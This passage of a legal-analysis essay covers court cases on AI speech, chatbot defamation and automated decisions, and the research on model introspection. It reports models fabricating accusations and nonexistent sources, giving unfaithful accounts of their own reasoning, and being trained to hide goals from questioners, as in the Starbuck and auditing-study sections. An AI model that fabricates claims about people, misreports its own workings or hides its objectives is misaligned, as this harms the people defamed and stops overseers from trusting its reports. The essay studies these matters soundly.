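Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about when software still expresses a human choice. In her first example, people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them. The First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting unsupervised. In her second, an algorithm shows users whatever it predicts they will like, and Barrett thought the First Amendment analysis might be different. In her third, a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful content, and a language model determines what counts as hateful. Barrett left open whether any human being has then chosen to exclude a particular view.

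Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, asked whether decisions that even an AI's programmers can't explain are as expressive as human ones. Counting Justice Barrett, four of the nine justices have raised the issue. The privacy group EPIC takes this as a sign that moderation by opaque algorithms may get less protection (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*). The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, also says Barrett's opinion may leave some kinds of curation less than fully protected, although it agrees with the court that platforms have the same power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages.

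ChatGPT's block on the name Brian Hood resembles Barrett's first example, because the filter presumably carried out somebody's choice. OpenAI called the block on the name David Mayer a mistake, so defending that block as expression would be odd.

The line in the newspaper's system prompt about unproven accusations is more like Barrett's third example. The lawyers chose the rule, but the model determined that an auditor's public report fell under it. Editors can arguably give vague rules to junior reporters without losing their rights, but a reporter is a person making a judgement, and Barrett was asking what happens when no person makes it. It seems reasonable to treat the omission as the newspaper's expression if the rule plainly covers the audit, and to doubt it if the omission depended entirely on how the model interpreted "unproven".

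The search tool that ranked the audit story sixth is like the second example because it matches articles to the reader's question without applying any view about what readers should know.

Whether a choice that results from tuning is the company's protected speech depends on what the developer wanted. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that training and fine-tuning are the developer's expressive decisions. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, likewise counts selecting training data, setting alignment objectives and designing guardrails as editorial choices. This argument is convincing if the developer told its raters to mark down accusations against named people. It is much less convincing for a training artifact such as ChatGPT's goblins, which are further from a human choice than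 anything in Barrett's examples, where the platform owners at least asked for hateful posts to be removed.

A company that knowingly keeps an artifact in its model has adopted it, and so has a better claim that the artifact is its protected speech than a company that doesn't know about it. It may seem perverse, though, that a company's rights should grow once it knows about a defect.

Even a deliberate choice may not be protected. Barrett noted that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, and asked whether it matters if executives abroad set a platform's policy. If DeepSeek's managers in China ordered a refusal, the First Amendment might therefore not protect it.

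Alito complained that the majority had taken NetChoice at its word, although the platforms had refused to disclose how their algorithms work. If protection depends on a human choice, a company claiming protection should have to produce evidence of that choice, such as its guidelines for raters or the request that put a name on a filter's list. Outsiders usually can't get these records.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

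In February 2024, a 14-year-old Florida boy, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where they play fictional characters and other roles. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

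In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech, so it did not need to say that its chatbots' words expressed its own views. On 21 May, a federal trial judge in Florida let the company raise that right on the users' behalf, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller raise the rights of young male customers. But the company also had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. It had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, and the judge found that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

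The judge quoted Barrett's questions and thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool in her third example than like an algorithm carrying out a human choice. The judge was therefore "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. That ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. For example, Boyd (2026) writes in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* that the court rejected the company's argument because chatbots don't produce speech.

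Barrett's questions are hard to apply to this case because she was asking whether a platform expresses itself when an AI deletes other people's posts, whereas Character Technologies was relying on the rights of readers. A reader may have an interest in a text even if nobody chose each sentence. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. But TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that the output lacks human intent and expressive purpose.

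The judge allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned its ideas or expressions. A company can therefore face liability for a chatbot before anyone has decided whether its output is speech. The distinction between defects and ideas would be hard to apply to editorial decisions, because a tendency to leave out accusations is part of how a product works but also affects the content it gives people.

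No higher court reviewed the order. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The question has since come up again in a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

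### Anderson v. TikTok

Eight weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used the ruling against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok recommended to her. In the challenge, people choke themselves until they pass out. Section 230 gives platforms immunity only for information that someone else provided. Shwartz (2024), in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.*, reasoned that it does not cover a platform's own recommendations, because *Moody* treats a curated feed as the platform's own expression.

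TikTok had made this easier by conceding that the algorithm described in the complaint was like those in *Moody*. Judge Patty Shwartz also limited the ruling to videos that TikTok had promoted to users who hadn't specifically requested them. If Nylah had searched for the challenge, TikTok might have looked more like a collection of other people's videos. Like TikTok's search function, an assistant responds to a user's question, but it also writes the answer.

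The second step is the weak one, because a selection can be the platform's expression under the Constitution while the selected video remains someone else's information under Section 230. The statute bars treating a service as the publisher of other people's information, and publishers select what they publish. Critics quoted in MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms* object that every service has to curate, so the ruling would leave the immunity with nothing to protect. McBrien (2024) welcomes the outcome but still disputes the court's reasoning (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*). Shwartz acknowledged that other appeals courts had taken a different view before *Moody*.

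Courts may also come to treat blocking and recommending differently. In August 2026, a federal trial court in San Jose refused to suspend a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (Masnick, 2026), which is hostile to the ruling, summarises it as protecting the blocking of speech but not its recommendation. In September, law professors argued to the federal appeals court for the western states that the First Amendment also protects judgements about how messages fit together in a compilation (MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026)). If Masnick's summary became the general rule, a company would have a better claim to protection for a filter that deleted the road contract than for a search tool that ranked it too low, although the reader would see the same answer.

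### If it is your speech, you answer for it

Many people find it unfair that a company can claim a choice when that brings rights and disown it when that brings a lawsuit. Shwartz quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that platforms are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when it could make them liable. Garcia's lawyers said the defendants "cannot have it both ways", as the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports. The argument can be set out like this:

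1. A model's choice is protected as the company's expression only if the choice is the company's own.
2. If a choice is the company's own, the company must answer for it.
3. Therefore, a company that claims protection for a model's choice as its own expression must answer for that choice.

Boyd illustrates the inconsistency with two companies. Google told the Munich court that its AI Overviews only conveyed what others had written, while Character Technologies claimed free speech in *Garcia*. Two companies can take different positions without either being inconsistent, but Google was also a defendant in *Garcia* and relied on the First Amendment there. Even so, Google wasn't clearly inconsistent, because the cases concerned different products under different laws and the defence in *Garcia* rested on the users' rights. The argument would apply to a company that told a judge that leaving out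 the road contract was its editorial judgement but told the reader that the AI writes its own answers.

The second premise is plausible if "answer for" means giving reasons, but false if it means paying. A company that calls something its judgement can hardly refuse to say what the judgement was. But the newspaper in the 1974 case owed the candidate nothing precisely because refusing to print his reply was an exercise of its own judgement. Newspapers have long had both a right to edit and legal protection against some of the consequences, though they remain liable for some of what they print. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) argues that there should likewise be liability for some of what chatbots say, such as false statements. An accurate answer that omits an allegation, however, is close to the centre of what editorial freedom protects. If the newspaper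 accepts the Calder omission as its own, the reader gains an explanation but probably no legal claim.

A company can avoid the argument by relying on its readers' rights, as Character Technologies did, because it then never claims the choice as its own. This approach works well against a law that bans certain answers, but badly for a company defending an omission. The imagined law on auditors' findings would give readers more information about Ruth Calder, and many of them would want it. Readers may also have an interest in answers that the government hasn't dictated. But the natural objection to the law is that it overrides the company's own editorial judgement, and a company that makes this objection has accepted the first premise.

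Defenders of platforms can also point out that Congress wrote Section 230 to let services moderate users' posts without becoming liable for them. Congress was responding to a state court decision that the operator of an online message board could be liable for its users' defamatory posts. On this view, a platform that claims both editorial freedom and immunity is using the law as Congress intended. That is a good argument for a platform, and perhaps even for one that moderates with AI. Crowell & Moring cite a 2024 decision, *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which a federal trial court held that a website did not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate content. The argument is weak for a company whose model writes the text, because the immunity covers only content that someone else provided.

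A developer that calls the omission an unintended result of training gives up most of its claim that the omission was its own speech, but it can still be responsible for carelessness. A company could consistently defend some of its model's choices as speech and disown others, as long as it sorted them by how they came about and not by which description helped in court.

A separate question is whether the law can force a company to give its reasons. The Texas and Florida laws also required platforms to explain removals to affected users, and Florida demanded a "thorough rationale" within seven days. One appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would burden speech too much, while another thought the platforms could simply expand their existing complaint systems. The U.S. Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether the duty unduly burdens expression. Alito remarked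 that platforms already make similar disclosures in Europe, "yet the sky has not fallen". A duty to explain an omission only when a reader complains would be lighter than Florida's, since the newspaper would have to write one letter about Ruth Calder instead of justifying every answer its assistant gives.

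## What the company must have known, and whether a model can testify about itself

The First Amendment limits when a speaker has to pay for a false statement, as well as when the government may dictate what a speaker says. Suppose the newspaper's assistant falsely tells readers that Ruth Calder has been to prison. A German court could forbid the statement without asking whether anyone was at fault. An American court could award Calder damages only if she proved fault, and because she is a mayor, the kind of fault required is very hard to prove.

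### Actual malice when nobody read the text

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that public officials suing over criticism of their official conduct must prove "actual malice". This means showing that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. The court later extended the rule to public figures such as celebrities and prominent activists, while private individuals can often win by proving negligence. The evidence of actual malice must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. The rule exists because a newspaper that had to pay for every honest mistake would also leave out many true accusations. In the summer of 2026, the court turned down an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz that, according to Masnick, was meant to overturn the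 rule.

If the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must also show who had the guilty state of mind. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware ruling about false statements by Google's AI, applies the rule that actual malice must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. In the 1964 case, the *Times* had articles in its own files that contradicted an advertisement it had printed, but the court would not infer that the staff responsible for the advertisement knew it was false. By the same reasoning, a developer doesn't know the truth about Calder just because it is somewhere in the training data.

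A court can ask what the reporter and editor of a newspaper article believed. But nobody at the newspaper or the AI company saw the sentence about prison before the reader did, so nobody there believed or doubted it. Taken literally, the rule would protect a company from public figures' claims over anything its model wrote, as long as no employee looked. Judges seem unwilling to go that far, and in *Bouck* Judge Seeborg remarked that Meta could not plead ignorance on the ground that software had done the review. Somebody's knowledge still has to count, and Volokh (2025) points out in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* that it must be the company's, not the AI's.

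### Walters v. OpenAI

The radio host Mark Walters tried to rely on what OpenAI knew about its model in general. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of the website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the whole document, it replied that it had no access to the internet. After two more attempts, it produced a summary anyway, in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money.

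Riehl was on the foundation's board and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up. Walters sued, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a Georgia trial court, gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds for the judgment: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had not shown any damage that the law could compensate.

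Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a program it knew would invent things. Cason answered, in a passage quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI could not run a language model without paying for every error, however careful the company was. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had not rebutted an expert who called the company's efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading". AEI reports that, for actual malice, Cason wanted evidence that somebody at OpenAI could have known this particular answer was probably wrong.

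Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be before someone deserves blame. Cason required something close to foresight of the particular error, which is reasonable when errors are rare and scattered. If a model invents an accusation in one of every hundred answers about public figures, a developer that knows the rate still has reason to expect no invention in any given answer. But errors can also cluster around one person. If most answers to the question "Has Ruth Calder been convicted of anything?" are false, and the people who run the model know it, they know that the next answer will probably be false too, and they could meet Cason's test without having read that answer.

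Cason also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison is a fair criticism of general warnings, because a standard notice under every answer doesn't show readers which one to distrust. It fits his own case less well. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit he was asking about began, so he had specific reasons to distrust that answer. AEI argues that the ruling encourages companies to warn users and to reduce errors. Goldman worries that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard by which courts then judge it.

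### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, had a much stronger record of complaints. He first learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive and chief scientist. He then exchanged emails with a Google employee, who wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck's lawyers sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

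The lawsuit is about 22 outputs, all from after those letters. The first five are dated 14 August 2025 and the last 17 October. According to Adams, Google did not contend that any of them was true. Google's AI wrote that at least eight women had accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. It often cited newspaper articles that did not exist. (Claims Journal describes the case as being about Bard, but Starbuck is not suing over Bard's earlier statements.)

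The complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025) also relies on what the AI wrote about itself. On 9 September, in reply to a user's prompt, Gemini wrote that its falsehoods were a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagreed with politically, rather than a bug. It also wrote that it had given false information about Starbuck to about 2,843,917 unique users. It later wrote that Google wanted to silence a critic, and said it was disclosing this to expose the company.

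Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations, draw every reasonable inference in his favour and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Adams described this standard as closer to possibility than to the "plausibility" that federal courts require. The court did not find that Google had built its AI to defame Starbuck or that 2.8 million people had read the falsehoods. It also did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can. Google did not rely on Section 230.

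Adams distinguished *Walters* mainly because Cason had ruled after both sides had exchanged evidence, including proof of what warnings Riehl had seen. Google said that it warned its users too, but its warnings were not in the complaint, so the court did not yet know their wording or who had seen them. The theories also differed, and a warning about accidental errors does little to rebut a claim that the company produced the errors on purpose.

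Adams noted that earlier courts had treated invented sources as evidence of actual malice, but the court's inference will be hard to sustain here. A reporter who invents a source knows it is false, whereas a model can invent one without any person knowing. To use the invented articles against Google, Starbuck will have to show that somebody there learned about them and let the model continue.

The case now goes to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Commentary in September, such as Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), still discussed the theory that the July ruling had allowed to proceed.

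### Can a model inspect its own design?

Adams called that theory "sensational" but would not discard it without evidence. The theory is that Google's AI can review and understand its own programming and design, that it therefore knows Google engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and that it reported this accurately to the user who asked.

The first step is doubtful because a model works only on the text it receives. That text includes its system prompt and the conversation so far, so it can repeat an instruction from the prompt much as it can repeat a sentence from the user. It does not include the model's own weights or the company's emails. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum and another computed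 the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, which matches what people write about arithmetic but not the process the researchers had traced.

Models do seem to have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey identified the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, added it artificially while a model was running, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable settings. This is evidence of introspection, because the concept was nowhere in the text. But it concerns only what is active in the model at that moment, and doesn't show that a model understands why a company chose its training data.

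A second experiment in the same study is a bigger problem for Starbuck's theory. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally, the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. So researchers could produce a false report of an intention by altering the states the report was based on.

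### Can a model know what it was trained to do?

The second step has better support. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues tuned models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two economic options, without ever describing the behaviour in words. The models trained on risky choices then described themselves as inclined to take risks. A model tuned to write code with security holes wrote, "The code I write is insecure," although nothing in the conversation could have revealed this.

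If Google had tuned Gemini to invent crimes for Starbuck, the model might therefore be able to report the habit. On 9 September, Gemini wrote that it had a "specific and dangerous tendency" to fabricate information about him. This appears to be true, but the model could have inferred it from the conversation, in which the user had already supplied Starbuck's name and pointed out fabrications. Betley and colleagues tested models that misbehaved only when a certain trigger appeared. They found that the models could sometimes tell they had a trigger but could not, by default, state what it was.

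A model's habit doesn't establish its developer's motive. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical data, one to ruin Starbuck and the other because nobody checked the data. The models have the same weights, so they will give the same answers, with the same probabilities, when someone asks why they were built. Introspection therefore couldn't distinguish the malicious company from the careless one. Information about the motive could reach a model only through text, such as a system prompt that stated it or an internal memo in the training data. Starbuck's complaint doesn't identify any such text.

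Some of the falsehoods may also have an ordinary explanation. According to Claims Journal, Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol riot. Four of the 22 Google outputs made much the same claim. Google's executives can't have engineered Meta's model, so the two companies' errors may share a cause, such as similar training data. Google's model may even have learned the association from news reports about the Meta case. But Starbuck says that when a woman asked him about the sexual assault claims, he showed her on his phone that other companies' AIs did not repeat them. That suggests a cause specific to Google, which could as easily be a defect as a plan.

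### Can we trust the report?

The third step assumes that a model will accurately state what it knows about itself. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that included a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A hint in the prompt should have been far easier to report than an executive's political motives.

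Training can improve such reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that was rewarded for admitting afterwards where it had broken its instructions. In tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke the rules and failed to admit it only 4.4% of the time. But the model could see both its instructions and its answer when it reported, and it may also have confessed to violations it had not committed, which the 4.4% figure does not count.

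None of these studies tested Gemini, and newer models may do better. But the studies are from the same period as the disputed outputs, which date from 2025.

The complaint itself contains evidence against the confession. Bard wrote that Google had acknowledged its errors and apologised to Starbuck, which the complaint says is untrue. Gemma, another of Google's models, wrote that it had invented accusations of sexual abuse, and in the same answer that the invented women had really complained of mistreatment at work. The figure of 2,843,917 users is especially suspect. A model's weights don't change as people use it, so they can't count its readers. To produce a real count, the model would need access to Google's usage records, and someone would have had to check millions of conversations for falsehoods about Starbuck. The complaint also lists the figure among the outputs of 9 September but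 gives the same number as the total on the day of filing, six weeks later, although Starbuck says the falsehoods never stopped.

Google argued that Starbuck was asking the court to believe that Google's AI lied about him but told the truth about itself. Adams replied that the court could not assume that the AI never told the truth. Adams is logically right, because a source that makes false statements can still make a true one about itself. At a trial, however, Starbuck would need a reason to believe this particular statement.

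### What a confession is worth

The confession is evidence of a plot only if a model that Google had built to defame Starbuck would be more likely to produce it than one that merely made mistakes. It might be less likely, because a company that secretly rigged its model would want the model to conceal the rigging. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and trained it not to reveal it. Three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the goal, while a fourth that could only question the model did not. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties, none of which the models reveal when asked directly.

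A model without a hidden goal might easily confess to having one. The internet is full of accusations that technology companies are biased, and of stories in which a machine turns against its maker. A user who keeps asking why the model lied invites that kind of explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model rigged with a hidden goal would confess in 30 of 100 such conversations and an ordinary one in 20. If the chance of rigging was 1% before the confession, it would be about 1.5% afterwards.

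Starbuck's lawyers or Google's could estimate the second of those numbers by putting the same series of questions to the same version of Gemini about other people, including supporters of Google and people who don't exist. If Gemini also produces confessions to plots against them, its confession about Starbuck is worthless. If it produces a confession only about Starbuck, in conversation after conversation and without leading questions, something in the product does distinguish him, and the lawyers should look for it.

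The complaint describes a crude comparison of this kind, in which Bard wrote arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to write any for executing "AOC", the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This is better evidence than the confession because it concerns what the model did. It is still only one pair of prompts, given to a model that is not the subject of the lawsuit, and Bard had already falsely portrayed Starbuck as an extremist.

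Courts often accept an employee's statement about their work as evidence against the employer. An engineer who says "we were told to go after Starbuck" may have been at the meeting. Volokh thinks a model's "admissions" are not even evidence of the facts, because the model wasn't there. A court can reject these "admissions" and still treat the AI's accusations as Google's own statements, as the Munich court would. A company is responsible for a false statement because it published it, but publishing a statement does not make it true, whether it is about Starbuck or about Google.

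A model's account of itself is most useful as a lead. Suppose a reader asks the newspaper's assistant why it left out Ruth Calder's road contract. If it replies that its instructions forbid it to repeat unproven accusations of corruption, it may be paraphrasing its system prompt, which the newspaper can check in a minute. If it replies that the AI company trained it to protect mayors, it is describing something it has no obvious access to. Good evidence for that claim would be the guidelines for raters, or messages in which someone asked for the protection, together with tests showing that the tuned model protects mayors more than the earlier version did. In Starbuck's case, the equivalent would be his name in a prompt or a set of training examples, and a Google employee who had put it there for that purpose.

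### Knowledge from complaints

Starbuck's letters to Google are a much more promising way to prove actual malice. Volokh, who dismisses the confession, thinks that continuing to publish the falsehoods after executives and lawyers knew about them might be enough. As Adams outlined it, this could work if the letters identified the false statements and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's outputs, and those people could have acted but did nothing.

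Complaints usually count for more against an AI company than against a newspaper. A newspaper normally receives a complaint after it has printed the article, so the complaint can't show what the editor knew at the time. A model writes a new answer for every user, so if it repeats a statement after a complaint, the company is publishing that statement again after being told about the problem. This legal point parallels the moral argument that a company which knows about an artifact and leaves it uncorrected has chosen to keep it.

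The courts have not settled how closely the next falsehood must resemble the one in the complaint. The alleged accusers' names changed from one output to the next, and the story about the shooting may have been new in October. The letters are not part of the court record, so nobody outside the case knows which claims they listed. It would be unreasonable to require a separate letter for each invented woman. A single letter about a single error should not be enough, but a company that knows its model regularly accuses a particular person of invented crimes also knows that the next unsupported accusation against that person is probably false, and that knowledge should suffice.

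The "brought home" rule is also hard to apply when knowledge and control are split within a company. A lawyer at Google may know that the accusations are false but have no power over the model, while an engineer with that power never sees the letter, so neither is both responsible and aware. Google argued that a letter to its legal department was not notice to the people in charge of the AI. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no part in policing the outputs, since managing such a system is a team effort. The most sensible reading of "the persons responsible" is those with the authority to correct or block an answer, and a company shouldn't be able to protect them by not forwarding letters. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. That would cover a company that withheld the letters from them on purpose, but probably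 not one that was merely disorganised.

A second case may test the argument sooner. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google stated that he was serving a life sentence, and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. In the series, Keene tries to get a confession from a suspected serial killer, so the AI may have confused the two men. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene amended his complaint to allege that AI Overviews still contained false claims about him in late September, long after he had told Google that they were wrong. If he can prove the dates, he doesn't need a theory about what the AI knows, because innocent confusion may explain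 the first answer but is a poor excuse for one that appeared more than a year later.

Google has argued in an Illinois case, apparently this one, that its disclaimers mean ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact (Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports the brief). If the court accepts that, Keene could lose even if Google knew everything, because the court would not need to decide whether Google was at fault.

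Relying on complaints can also lead a company to suppress true statements. A letter that calls a statement false doesn't prove that it is, and people who have done something wrong send such letters too. If Peter Calder's lawyer writes to the AI company that the allegation about the road contract is a lie, the safest way for the company to avoid liability is to block the allegation, even though it is true and important. The actual malice standard protects a company that keeps the allegation, since a denial alone doesn't show that the company knew it was false. The company can check the county auditor's report to confirm that the auditor made the allegation. It could have checked Starbuck's letters in much the same way, by searching for the newspaper articles its AI had cited, which did not exist.

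## Responsibility when institutions decide about people with bought-in models

When a bank refuses a loan based on another company's score, the customer is in much the same position as the reader of the newspaper's assistant. The bank may not know why the system produced its result, and the company that does know does not deal with the customer. Courts have been handling this problem for about a decade, mostly in cases about jobs, credit, welfare benefits and prison sentences.

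### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk. Its maker treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the program had reached the scores.

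In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He could check the answers and public records that went into his risk scores, and the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. But the court ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that are enough on their own to support the sentence. The report must also warn judges that the weighting is secret. These conditions are hard to enforce, because a judge who has read "high risk" can nearly always find another reason in the file. Still, the court allowed a secret score only on the basis that the judge's reasons did not depend on it.

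Houston's school district paid the software company SAS to score teachers by how much their pupils' test results had improved, and a teacher could lose their job over a low score. Because SAS kept its program secret and the district did not verify the results, a typing error could have led to a teacher's dismissal without anyone noticing. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

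The judge's ruling let SAS keep its program a trade secret, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for such decisions. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

### Robodebt and the choice inside a calculation

The main problem with Robodebt, a debt recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019, was how it calculated and pursued debts, not secrecy. The scheme compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person sent no further evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had honestly reported no income.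 The government then demanded money back, and people had to prove that they did not owe it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The division was correct, but officials had chosen to assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight and to make them disprove the result. In 2023 a royal commission found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". According to a federal judge, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

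Robodebt is a useful example of agency laundering because it shows that a policy can look like a calculation even when the calculation is simple. It involved no vendor's secret model, and anybody could have done the sum on paper. If the newspaper told its reader that the search tool "just returns the most relevant articles", it would also be presenting a policy as a calculation, on a smaller scale, because people defined relevance and set the limit at five.

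### When the score is the decision

EU data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender decided whether to grant the loan. The court reasoned that the customer would otherwise lack protection, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

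In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled on what explanation a customer can demand. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed if the data had been different. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

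An explanation of that kind would suit the newspaper's assistant. If the search tool caused the omission, the reader could be satisfied with one sentence saying that the answer would have mentioned Ruth Calder's road contract if the tool had passed on six articles instead of five.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor as agent

In the United States, the leading case on the vendor's own responsibility was filed in February 2023 and has not reached trial. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that every one rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday but not the employers.

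American discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday had never considered employing Mobley. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the complaint did not support any of his theories about Workday's role. He filed a more detailed one, and on 12 July 2024 Lin accepted one of the theories.

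According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. An appeals court held in 1984 that an agent can be independently liable if the employer has handed it functions that employers traditionally perform. Mobley alleged that employers had handed one of those functions, rejecting applicants, to Workday's software. Lin added that an artificial distinction between human and software decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

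The theory does not cover every company whose software an employer uses. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. Lin thought Workday was different because, on Mobley's account, its software took part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

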